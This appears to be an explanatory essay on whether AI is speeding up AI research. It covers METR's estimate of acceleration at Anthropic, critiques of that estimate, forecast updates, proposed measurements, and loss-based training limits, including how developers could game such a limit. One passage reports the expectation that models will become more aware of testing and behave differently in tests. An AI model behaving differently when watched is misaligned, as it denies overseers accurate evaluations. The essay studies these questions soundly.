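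Institutions could still affect the loop indirectly. Slow adoption reduces the revenue that pays for chips, and governments can restrict research or data centre construction. These constraints matter most if progress still needs more hardware. If AI could start and run its own companies, its effects might no longer depend on how quickly existing organisations change.

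## Is AI already speeding up the search for efficiency?

AI is probably already speeding up the search for efficiency at Anthropic, but outsiders can't tell by how much. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for about four-fifths of the acceleration. In response, some forecasters predicted that fully automated AI research would arrive at least a year earlier than they had previously expected. Critics think much of the gain came from extra chips, or from a training method that OpenAI had scaled up a year earlier.

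### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from mid-August to late October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, but accepts free use of their models.

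METR's main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's internal capabilities index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's estimate for well-specified tasks is "around twice" as fast, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

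*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the new trend at about 29 points a year, so the old one must have been about 15. If ten times more training compute is worth about 11 points, as on Epoch AI's index, effective compute used to grow about 25-fold a year and now grows about 430-fold. Because the scale is logarithmic, doubling the pace roughly squares the yearly gain. The 430-fold figure is not a compute multiplier, because the conversion from points to compute may not hold for models this strong, and part of the gain may come from models working longer on each question.

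METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain and that other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Working on its own, AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

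Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR, the company wanted to remove details "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and most of the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers can therefore examine the benchmark trend but have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

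Anthropic's own estimates are close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

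The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace of progress from before AI contributed much, if AI is a plausible cause of the increase. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the company's July models had already crossed their early warning threshold. It agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

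### From a doubled pace to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

On a logarithmic scale, the growth of effective compute is the growth of training compute plus the growth of the compute multipliers. If the total doubles and training compute grows no faster than before, the multipliers have to supply all of the increase:

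new growth of multipliers ÷ old growth = 2 + g_C / g_A

Here g_C and g_A are the old logarithmic growth rates of training compute and of the multipliers. If compute used to grow fivefold a year and algorithms improved sixfold, the ratio is 2.9. If compute only doubled and algorithms improved fifteenfold, the ratio is about 2.3. The second pair of figures fits Kaplan's description of Anthropic better. Cotra puts the ratio at 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

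Researchers also need experiment compute to find new multipliers. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that

research output = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If compute stays on its old path, doubling research output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, which gives Cotra's range of 4 to 9. In general, if labour has weight a, the required speed-up is the ratio for the multipliers, raised to the power 1/a. The table shows how much the required speed-up depends on a.

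| Weight on labour | Multipliers grow 2 times faster | 2.5 times faster | 3 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

The formula also assumes that extra labour can always make up for missing compute. An elasticity of substitution of 0.5 would cap the gain from extra labour at a doubling, so a ratio of 2.5 would be impossible. If METR is right and experiment compute stayed on its old path, then the bottleneck can't be that tight. If experiment compute grew faster than before, the acceleration is only weak evidence about the bottleneck.

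Cotra's last adjustment is for diminishing returns. Faster researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to keep progress at the new pace. Suppose research input had to triple every year to sustain the old pace, which is roughly how fast Cunningham and colleagues think it grew. At twice the pace, researchers go through two years' worth of ideas in one, so research input must grow ninefold that year. AI has to supply the extra factor of three, which takes nine times more labour with equal weights. The required speed-up therefore rises from 4 at the start to 10 after five months and 36 after a year.

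Cotra's own figure, after several months of faster progress, is about 10, though it could plausibly be substantially higher or lower. The calculation is very sensitive to how fast the multipliers grow. If they grow three times as fast instead of twice as fast, the requirement after the same five months rises from 9 to about 56.

A tenfold speed-up here means that each researcher gets ten days of work out of every day. That is usually a bigger gain than turning each researcher into a team of ten, since ten people working side by side rarely get ten times as much done. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that AI gives a fourfold speed-up if the company would be indifferent between keeping it and having staff who work four times as fast at everything, including meetings, without AI. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that post in April 2026, thought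 it very unlikely at the time that Anthropic had reached even a fourfold speed-up.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff now informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up, which fits the calculation surprisingly well. But self-reports are weak evidence. METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own research showing that such answers tend to be badly calibrated.

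Experiments give firmer but narrower results. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using a randomly assigned AI model. Those using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight hours with the older Claude Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Four such gains in a row would multiply to a roughly tenfold speed-up if each applied to everything a researcher does, but an experiment on one programming task can't show that they would.

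### Tadepalli and the extra chips

Cotra's calculation assumes that compute for experiments stays on its previous trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that any sensible company would move more chips into research if AI let researchers write experiments several times faster, because chips to run those experiments would become more valuable.

Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute. If AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company also gives them K times the compute, research speeds up by K^0.55 × K^0.45, which equals K. AI then has to make researchers only 2.5 times as productive for multipliers to grow 2.5 times faster, instead of the 5.3 times in the table. This calculation leaves out diminishing returns, but it shows that Cotra's tenfold figure depends heavily on how much experiment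 compute grew.

Counting experiment compute separately also reduces the credit AI gets. On a logarithmic scale, labour supplies 55% of the speed-up and compute 45%. Applying that split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the speed-up to AI and 36% to experiment compute, with the other 20% coming from neither, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post. Of METR's 1.9-fold pace, AI would then account for an acceleration of about 1.4 instead of 1.7.

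METR's public findings are compatible with this reading, since growth in experiment compute could have sped up even if growth in training compute did not. One researcher METR interviewed said that people could now "spam 10 ideas", and another reported being limited only by ideas and compute, no longer by code. METR said it saw no significant shortage of experiment compute over the next twelve months, but Tadepalli replies that this may be because Anthropic can keep adding more.

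The weakest assumption is that the cost of each additional chip for research stays the same. Anthropic has to buy chips or take them away from training and customers, and both get harder as it needs more. On Tadepalli's numbers, AI's share returns to 80% only if that cost rises about 2.5-fold each time experiment compute doubles. METR's figure would also hold if the weight on labour were near 0.9, but Epoch AI's estimates suggest that laboratories spend less on staff than on research compute, which points to a weight below 0.55.

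Published spending figures don't settle the matter. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But spending was already growing at about that rate before October 2025, so fast growth alone can't explain an acceleration. Tadepalli's argument requires compute for experiments to have grown faster than before, and the total doesn't show whether it did because it also includes compute for serving customers.

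Part of the disagreement is about whether to credit AI with the effect of the extra chips. Doing so is reasonable if the chips became useful only because AI could write so many experiments, and Tadepalli suspects that METR counted it this way. The choice matters a great deal for a software intelligence explosion, because a speed-up that needed several times more experiment compute would be smaller on fixed hardware.

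### One doubling for each company

If nostalgebraist is right that OpenAI and Anthropic each doubled their speed once, about a year apart, AI assistance may have contributed little to Anthropic's acceleration. If it had added a second doubling to the one from reasoning models, the frontier would now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, rather than twice. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's doubling, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

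METR's results fit this account in one respect. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration since October 2025 was 1.4 instead of 1.9, as one would expect if Anthropic were partly catching up with a pace that others had already reached. METR offers two other explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

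Other facts fit the catch-up explanation less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ten-point gain suggests that Anthropic was already getting a lot from reinforcement learning in early 2025, well before the bend. Anthropic's old pace of about 15 AECI points a year was also close to the 13 points a year that reasoning models gained on the public index after 2024. On those figures, Anthropic's new pace of 29 points a year is too fast to be only catching up. However, the gaps between models differ somewhat on the two indices, and nostalgebraist finds that Anthropic's bend on the public index is about the same size as OpenAI's was.

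METR and nostalgebraist could also both be partly right. METR accepts that other causes contributed in late 2025, and its 80% refers to the current acceleration. Reinforcement learning might have started the faster pace, and AI assistance might have sustained it as the gains from reinforcement learning shrank. Cotra reads the report this way, but adds that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing it. The public data can't rule out the simpler explanation, because after 2024 the frontier stayed at its faster pace for at least a year with little help from AI.

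Larger models may also explain some of the rise. On dprkay's replot of METR's graph, the scores fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, but they don't fit a jump alone. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, much of the evidence for the steeper slope comes from unreleased models. Including the latest of them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9, while someone looking only at public models could still see a single jump.

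### The AI Futures Project changes its forecast

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, changed its forecasts more than most. But in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expected dates had become only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. They use this term for AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

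In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that system to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is close to the usual definition of superintelligence. METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. They calculate that it implies a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which is about the result if AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9. That is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

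They used several methods to turn this into dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent rise in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research work it has automated | Late 2027 |
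| Extending staff reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because each relies on METR's estimate, Anthropic's own data or both. But the straight-line methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, so they don't build in the feedback they are meant to predict.

The earliest date deserves the most caution. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration this large by November. Keeping only the simulations that match METR's figure therefore discards nearly all of them and treats an uncertain estimate as fact. If METR was five times as likely to report such a figure when it was true as when it was false, the chance that it is true would rise from 4% to only about 17%. The model may also be wrong, as Lifland and colleagues suspect, but they haven't established where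 the error is, so its forecasts beyond 2026 are hard to trust too.

METR's evidence should still raise forecasts of how much AI speeds up progress. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Even with the lower share that Tadepalli attributes to AI, the speedup is about 1.4 times.

### Why a second acceleration would mean more

One speed-up shows that AI can help with AI research, but not that the help compounds. A company that adopts a good tool can double its pace of progress and then stay at that pace, as it would after hiring many more people. The speed-up compounds only if the better models it produces raise the pace again. Cotra's essay makes the same distinction in its subtitle, where superintelligence within a year follows only "if acceleration compounds".

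If diminishing returns are as steep as in the example above, AI's help has to grow ninefold over a year just to keep progress at twice the old rate. So AI could be getting much more useful to researchers even if AECI keeps rising by the same 29 points a year. In that case, AI would be helping to improve AI, but not enough to cause an explosion.

If Anthropic's pace roughly doubled again, to about 55 points a year, the second acceleration would be harder to explain without compounding. The company can scale up reinforcement learning from a low level only once, and the first Mythos model can produce only one jump, so neither would explain it. Extra compute for experiments still could, so the acceleration would be stronger evidence of compounding if the company's supply of research chips had not also started growing faster.

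Faster progress at a different company doesn't count as the second acceleration. For example, the bend that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's pretraining loss may come mostly from the delayed improvements and spare computing capacity that gw describes. The two estimates for Anthropic, 1.7 and later 1.9, describe the same bend, and the later one just includes more models, so the rise doesn't show that the pace increased twice.

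## Which measurements would tell the views apart?

The most useful measurements would hold computing power fixed while another factor changes. Efficiency may grow through many small improvements at a fairly steady rate, mostly through a few large advances with long waits between them, or through a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the search for better methods. Public trends can't show which view is right, because laboratories have recently added chips, AI help and new methods all at once.

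CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out. Benchmarks alone aren't enough to do either, and outsiders depend almost entirely on the patchy information that AI companies choose to release. Companies could learn much more by experimenting on their own models, and outsiders could run cheap versions of some of the same tests.

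### New methods on last year's compute

Davidson wants AI companies to publish how efficient this year's methods are on last year's compute, which strips out scale dependence.

The test takes little compute if a company runs it at several smaller sizes. Runs of 10^21, 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP add up to about 1.1 × 10^24, less than 4% of the 3 × 10^25 FLOP that the company in Davidson's example uses for its best model. If the compute multiplier is 3 at every size, the new methods would help just as much without more hardware. If it rises from 1.2 in the smallest run to 3 in the largest, much of the gain depends on growing compute.

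A company that has kept its old code and training data can make the same comparison for each half-year since 2023, rather than wait years for a trend. Steady progress would give similar multipliers each time. If large advances dominate, most multipliers should be close to 1 and one or two should be very large. If gains help produce further gains, the multipliers should rise from one half-year to the next. Outsiders can do this only with public methods and data, as Patel and Han did with runs of up to 10^19 FLOP.

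Methods developed for a huge run may do badly in a small one until somebody adjusts their settings, which would make their benefit look more scale-dependent than it is. The comparison has to include reinforcement learning, or it will miss much of recent progress. A company could put the old and new base models through the same reinforcement learning before testing them, although training that suits one may not suit the other.

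### Old methods on this year's compute

The reverse test would check how much past progress came from a few large inventions. Gundlach and colleagues credited most of the gain up to 2023 to the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, but their largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP. A university could train an LSTM with a hundred times more compute, then measure how much compute a modern Transformer needs to reach the same loss.

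On the fitted curves, the Transformer's lead should grow about 3.6-fold when the LSTM's compute rises from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, and the total gain by 2023 is 3,360. If the gap between the two exponents is 25% smaller than measured, the lead should grow only 2.8-fold and the total gain falls to 485. If the gap is 25% larger, the lead should grow 4.5-fold and the total gain rises to about 36,000. One fairly small experiment could therefore narrow this range, which now spans almost two orders of magnitude. It would need several runs of each design, because the difference between 2.8 and 3.6 is only about 2% of the reducible loss. The LSTM would also need as much tuning as the Transformer.

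This test covers past progress, and a large scale-dependent advance in 2017 doesn't make another one likely in 2027. A frontier laboratory could run a more relevant test by training models with its 2023 methods at a range of scales, up to that of its latest models. If the 2023 methods fall further behind current ones as the runs grow, the laboratory should look for the one or two changes responsible. If they trail by the same factor at every scale, scale dependence has contributed little since 2023.

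### Separating AI help from extra chips

A software intelligence explosion would have to happen on roughly fixed hardware, so the closest historical comparison is a period when both training compute and experiment compute were flat. Flat training compute alone isn't enough for this comparison. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but Tadepalli still attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI because of experiment compute.

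Periods of flat compute may be rare, and evidence from them may be misleading. A company might hold compute flat because its last large training run was disappointing, or because it is busy making models cheaper. Methods it adopts in a flat quarter may come from experiments it ran the quarter before. According to gw, two years of OpenAI's research reached its models all at once, so release dates are weak evidence of when methods were discovered.

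An experiment would avoid these problems. A laboratory could randomly assign research projects to four groups, with or without AI help and with a normal or a much larger supply of chips. Suppose AI makes a researcher ten times as productive and the larger supply has ten times as many chips. The table shows how fast research would go, compared with the group that has neither AI help nor extra chips, for three values of σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. The calculation gives researchers and compute equal weight.

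| Group | σ = 2.58 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI help only | 4.6 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| More chips only | 4.6 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A company that gives its researchers AI and more chips at the same time will see a tenfold speed-up in all three cases, so it could not tell whether the speed-up would persist on fixed hardware. Measuring the speed-up in the group with AI help but no extra chips would show this directly.

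In *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, Davidson recommended randomised trials of this kind, along with staff surveys and tests of whether AI can complete hard research tasks alone. Few researchers would accept months without AI, so a company might withhold only its newest model. METR's pilot with Claude Fable 5 and the older Opus 4.6 worked this way. Comparing successive models is also better than withholding all AI for detecting self-reinforcing gains, because these require each new model to speed up research by more than the last one did.

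The trial should measure the compute multipliers that each group finds, since people can write far more code without making better discoveries. But most research ideas fail, so the trial would need many projects and several months. Researchers without the new model could still pick up ideas from colleagues who have it, or build on code it has already written. Either would make AI help look less valuable than it is. A trial limited to short, well-defined tasks could overstate its value, because AI may help much less with deciding what to try.

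### What Anthropic has started to report

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. It includes first figures from inside the company, which Anthropic warned would shift if developers agreed to slow down. Its chief executive had called for leading developers to coordinate a slowdown days earlier.

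Measuring how companies allocate compute would help most with the dispute between METR and Tadepalli. Faster growth in experiment compute from around October 2025, when the index bends, would support Tadepalli's explanation, while an unchanged growth rate would support METR's. The test requires the absolute amount of experiment compute over time. Percentages alone aren't enough, because a company that always spends 60% of its compute on experiments has four times as much experiment compute once its total has grown fourfold.

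Compute is also comparatively easy to check. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

The share of research done by AI is harder to interpret, because the speed-up depends on how much work is left to people. If AI did half of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go twice as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. An increase from 90% to 99% therefore matters more than one from zero to 50%, and when the share is close to 100%, a small error in measuring it greatly changes the estimated speed-up. Anthropic also wants to identify a qualitative shift from AI that collaborates with researchers to AI that leads, for example by choosing the direction of research.

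Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. The value of this depends on what the evaluators can publish. METR also had unusual access, and the public still can't see most of the evidence it found informative.

Cotra quotes Anthropic's stock-market filing, which says the company "may imminently meet" its own safety threshold for dramatic acceleration. Meeting it would not show which view is right, because the pace of progress could double once without compounding.

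### Fresh questions for small models

How much further efficiency can rise depends partly on how much a small model can do. Public benchmarks are poor guides to this because their questions can end up in training data. A better test would use two sets of 1,000 unpublished questions, one on obscure facts and one on problems that need reasoning but little knowledge. Testers could keep the questions private by running open models on their own computers, choosing models of similar size released in different years. The facts would have to predate the training of every model tested.

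If the Densing Law held for facts, a new model should score about 16 points higher than a year-old model of the same size. Li's trend implies a gain of less than 2 points. With 1,000 questions, chance typically moves a score near 50% by about 1.6 points, so the test could easily distinguish the two predictions. On the reasoning problems, testers should limit the length of answers and record each model's training compute, to rule out gains from longer answers or longer training.

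Laboratories could separately repeat the experiments with invented biographies whenever a new network design appears. A design that stored far more than 2 bits per parameter would be surprising. They would learn more by giving a small model and a large one the same search tools and unpublished research tasks that each take days. If the small model did about as well, today's large models would have a lot of unused capacity.

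These tests can't separate all three views. A steady rise in small models' scores fits both ordinary progress and an early feedback loop. But a single model far above the trend, followed by others once its method became known, would be good evidence of a large advance.

New questions also become less useful as models improve. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

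### Predicting abilities before training

Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. Such a prediction would be hard to disprove, because people can nearly always find something impressive in a new model after the fact.

Researchers could test the claim by filing a dated list of tasks with an outside evaluator before training starts. For each task, they would give the probability that the model succeeds when its loss reaches each of several values. The developer would save a copy of the model at each of those values, put every copy through the same reinforcement learning and test them all. Comparing these forecasts with a second set, based only on the trend in a capabilities index, would show whether knowing the loss improves the predictions.

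For example, if researchers give each of 50 tasks a 30% chance of success, they should expect about 15 successes. If the tasks were independent, the count would usually vary by about 3, so 30 successes would be very surprising. But tasks are rarely independent, since improvement in one skill can lead to success on many of them at once. The exercise would therefore have to cover several losses, and preferably several companies, before anyone could conclude much from it.

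Even a real surprise wouldn't prove that efficiency had jumped, so researchers would have to check the compute multiplier for the same period. An ability could also seem to arrive late if a model behaves differently in tests, and Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when people are testing them.

### Should loss set a limit?

Pachocki wants AI developers to agree on training limits based on loss and other measurements. According to the passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, he believes that surprising abilities emerge mainly through better compression, so a measure based on loss could work for all developers, however much of their research AI has automated. Developers would not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One such milestone might be a successor to today's monitors, which read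 a model's written reasoning. Developers would then agree on the next limit.

A limit on loss has a clear advantage over a limit on compute. If a method becomes three times as efficient, a developer can train a stronger model without exceeding a compute limit, but that model would still reach a loss limit. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR employee who prefers loss to compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

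One drawback Kaplan sees in using loss as a limit is that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. According to Lorica's summary, Anthropic worries that such a limit would give laboratories a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, although that brings its own alignment problems. Anthropic also worries that laboratories could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

The second worry is directly about jumps. If efficiency tripled every year, a ninefold gain would build up during a two-year pause in training stronger models. At 11 index points for each factor of ten, a developer could add about 10 points as soon as the pause ended, on top of any gain from new chips. Zach Stein-Perlman makes a similar objection in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, and prefers limits on compute. A strict cap on research compute would also have a scientific benefit, because it would hold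 that compute flat for a period, which has no equivalent in the historical data.

A developer could also cheat by deliberately making a model bad at predicting something unimportant. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Suppose 1% of tokens contain a Z and the model gives each of them a probability of one in a million. Its loss on those tokens would be 13.8, which would raise its average loss from 0.70 to about 0.83. It would look like a much weaker model while losing very little that customers care about. An inspector who examined the loss token by token would catch this crude trick but might miss a subtler one. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to game than most alternatives, and agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is not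 enough.

Comparing companies is easier. Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its models' loss per token, but both companies could report loss per byte on the same test text.

Larsen and colleagues conclude that a loss limit would be good but weaker than other ways to slow development, and could be part of a larger system. Kaplan also wants to work on shared measures, and argues that a complete system would have to make up for the weaknesses of loss. Loss is also most useful alongside compute figures and test scores after reinforcement learning when the aim is to tell the three views apart. Cotra and Denain discuss what further data would help interpret OpenAI's series of 13 models. The training compute for each model would be especially valuable.

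### What to look for by the end of 2027

Outsiders can test nostalgebraist's claim without any company's help. If large-scale reinforcement learning speeds up each company's progress only once, other developers should show one similar acceleration when they adopt it, even if they use little AI in their research, and OpenAI and Anthropic should not show a second. WeirdML showed no acceleration in Epoch AI's comparison of four measures, so a new acceleration that also appeared there would be harder to attribute to training for programming and mathematics.

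The table compares what we would expect to see if each view were right. Several views could be partly right, for instance if AI helped make one large discovery and the easy ideas then ran out.

| Possible observation | Steady gains | Rare large advances | Self-reinforcing gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier from six months of new methods, at fixed training compute | Similar each time | Usually near 1, occasionally very large | Larger each time |
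| Largest single method's share of a year's gain | Small | More than half | No clear prediction |
| 2023 methods trained at today's scale | Trail by a similar factor at every size | Trail by much more in large runs, if the advance is scale-dependent | No clear prediction |
| Progress while experiment compute is flat | Continues, perhaps more slowly | Little, unless a discovery happens to fall in the period | Keeps accelerating |
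| Randomised trials with successive AI models | Similar speed-up from each model | Large speed-up on routine work, little on new ideas | Growing speed-up, including on new ideas and without extra chips |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Falls more slowly once stored-up gains run out | Levels off, then drops after one identifiable change | Falls faster than in 2026 without faster growth in compute |
| Anthropic's capabilities index | Stays near 29 points a year or slows | Steps up once, then returns to its earlier slope | Accelerates again without faster growth in research chips |
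| New small models on unpublished reasoning problems | Improve at a regular pace | One model leaps ahead and others copy its method | Improve faster with each generation |
| Abilities forecast before training | Mostly arrive near the forecast date | Many arrive early after one change of method | Arrive early repeatedly, by growing margins |
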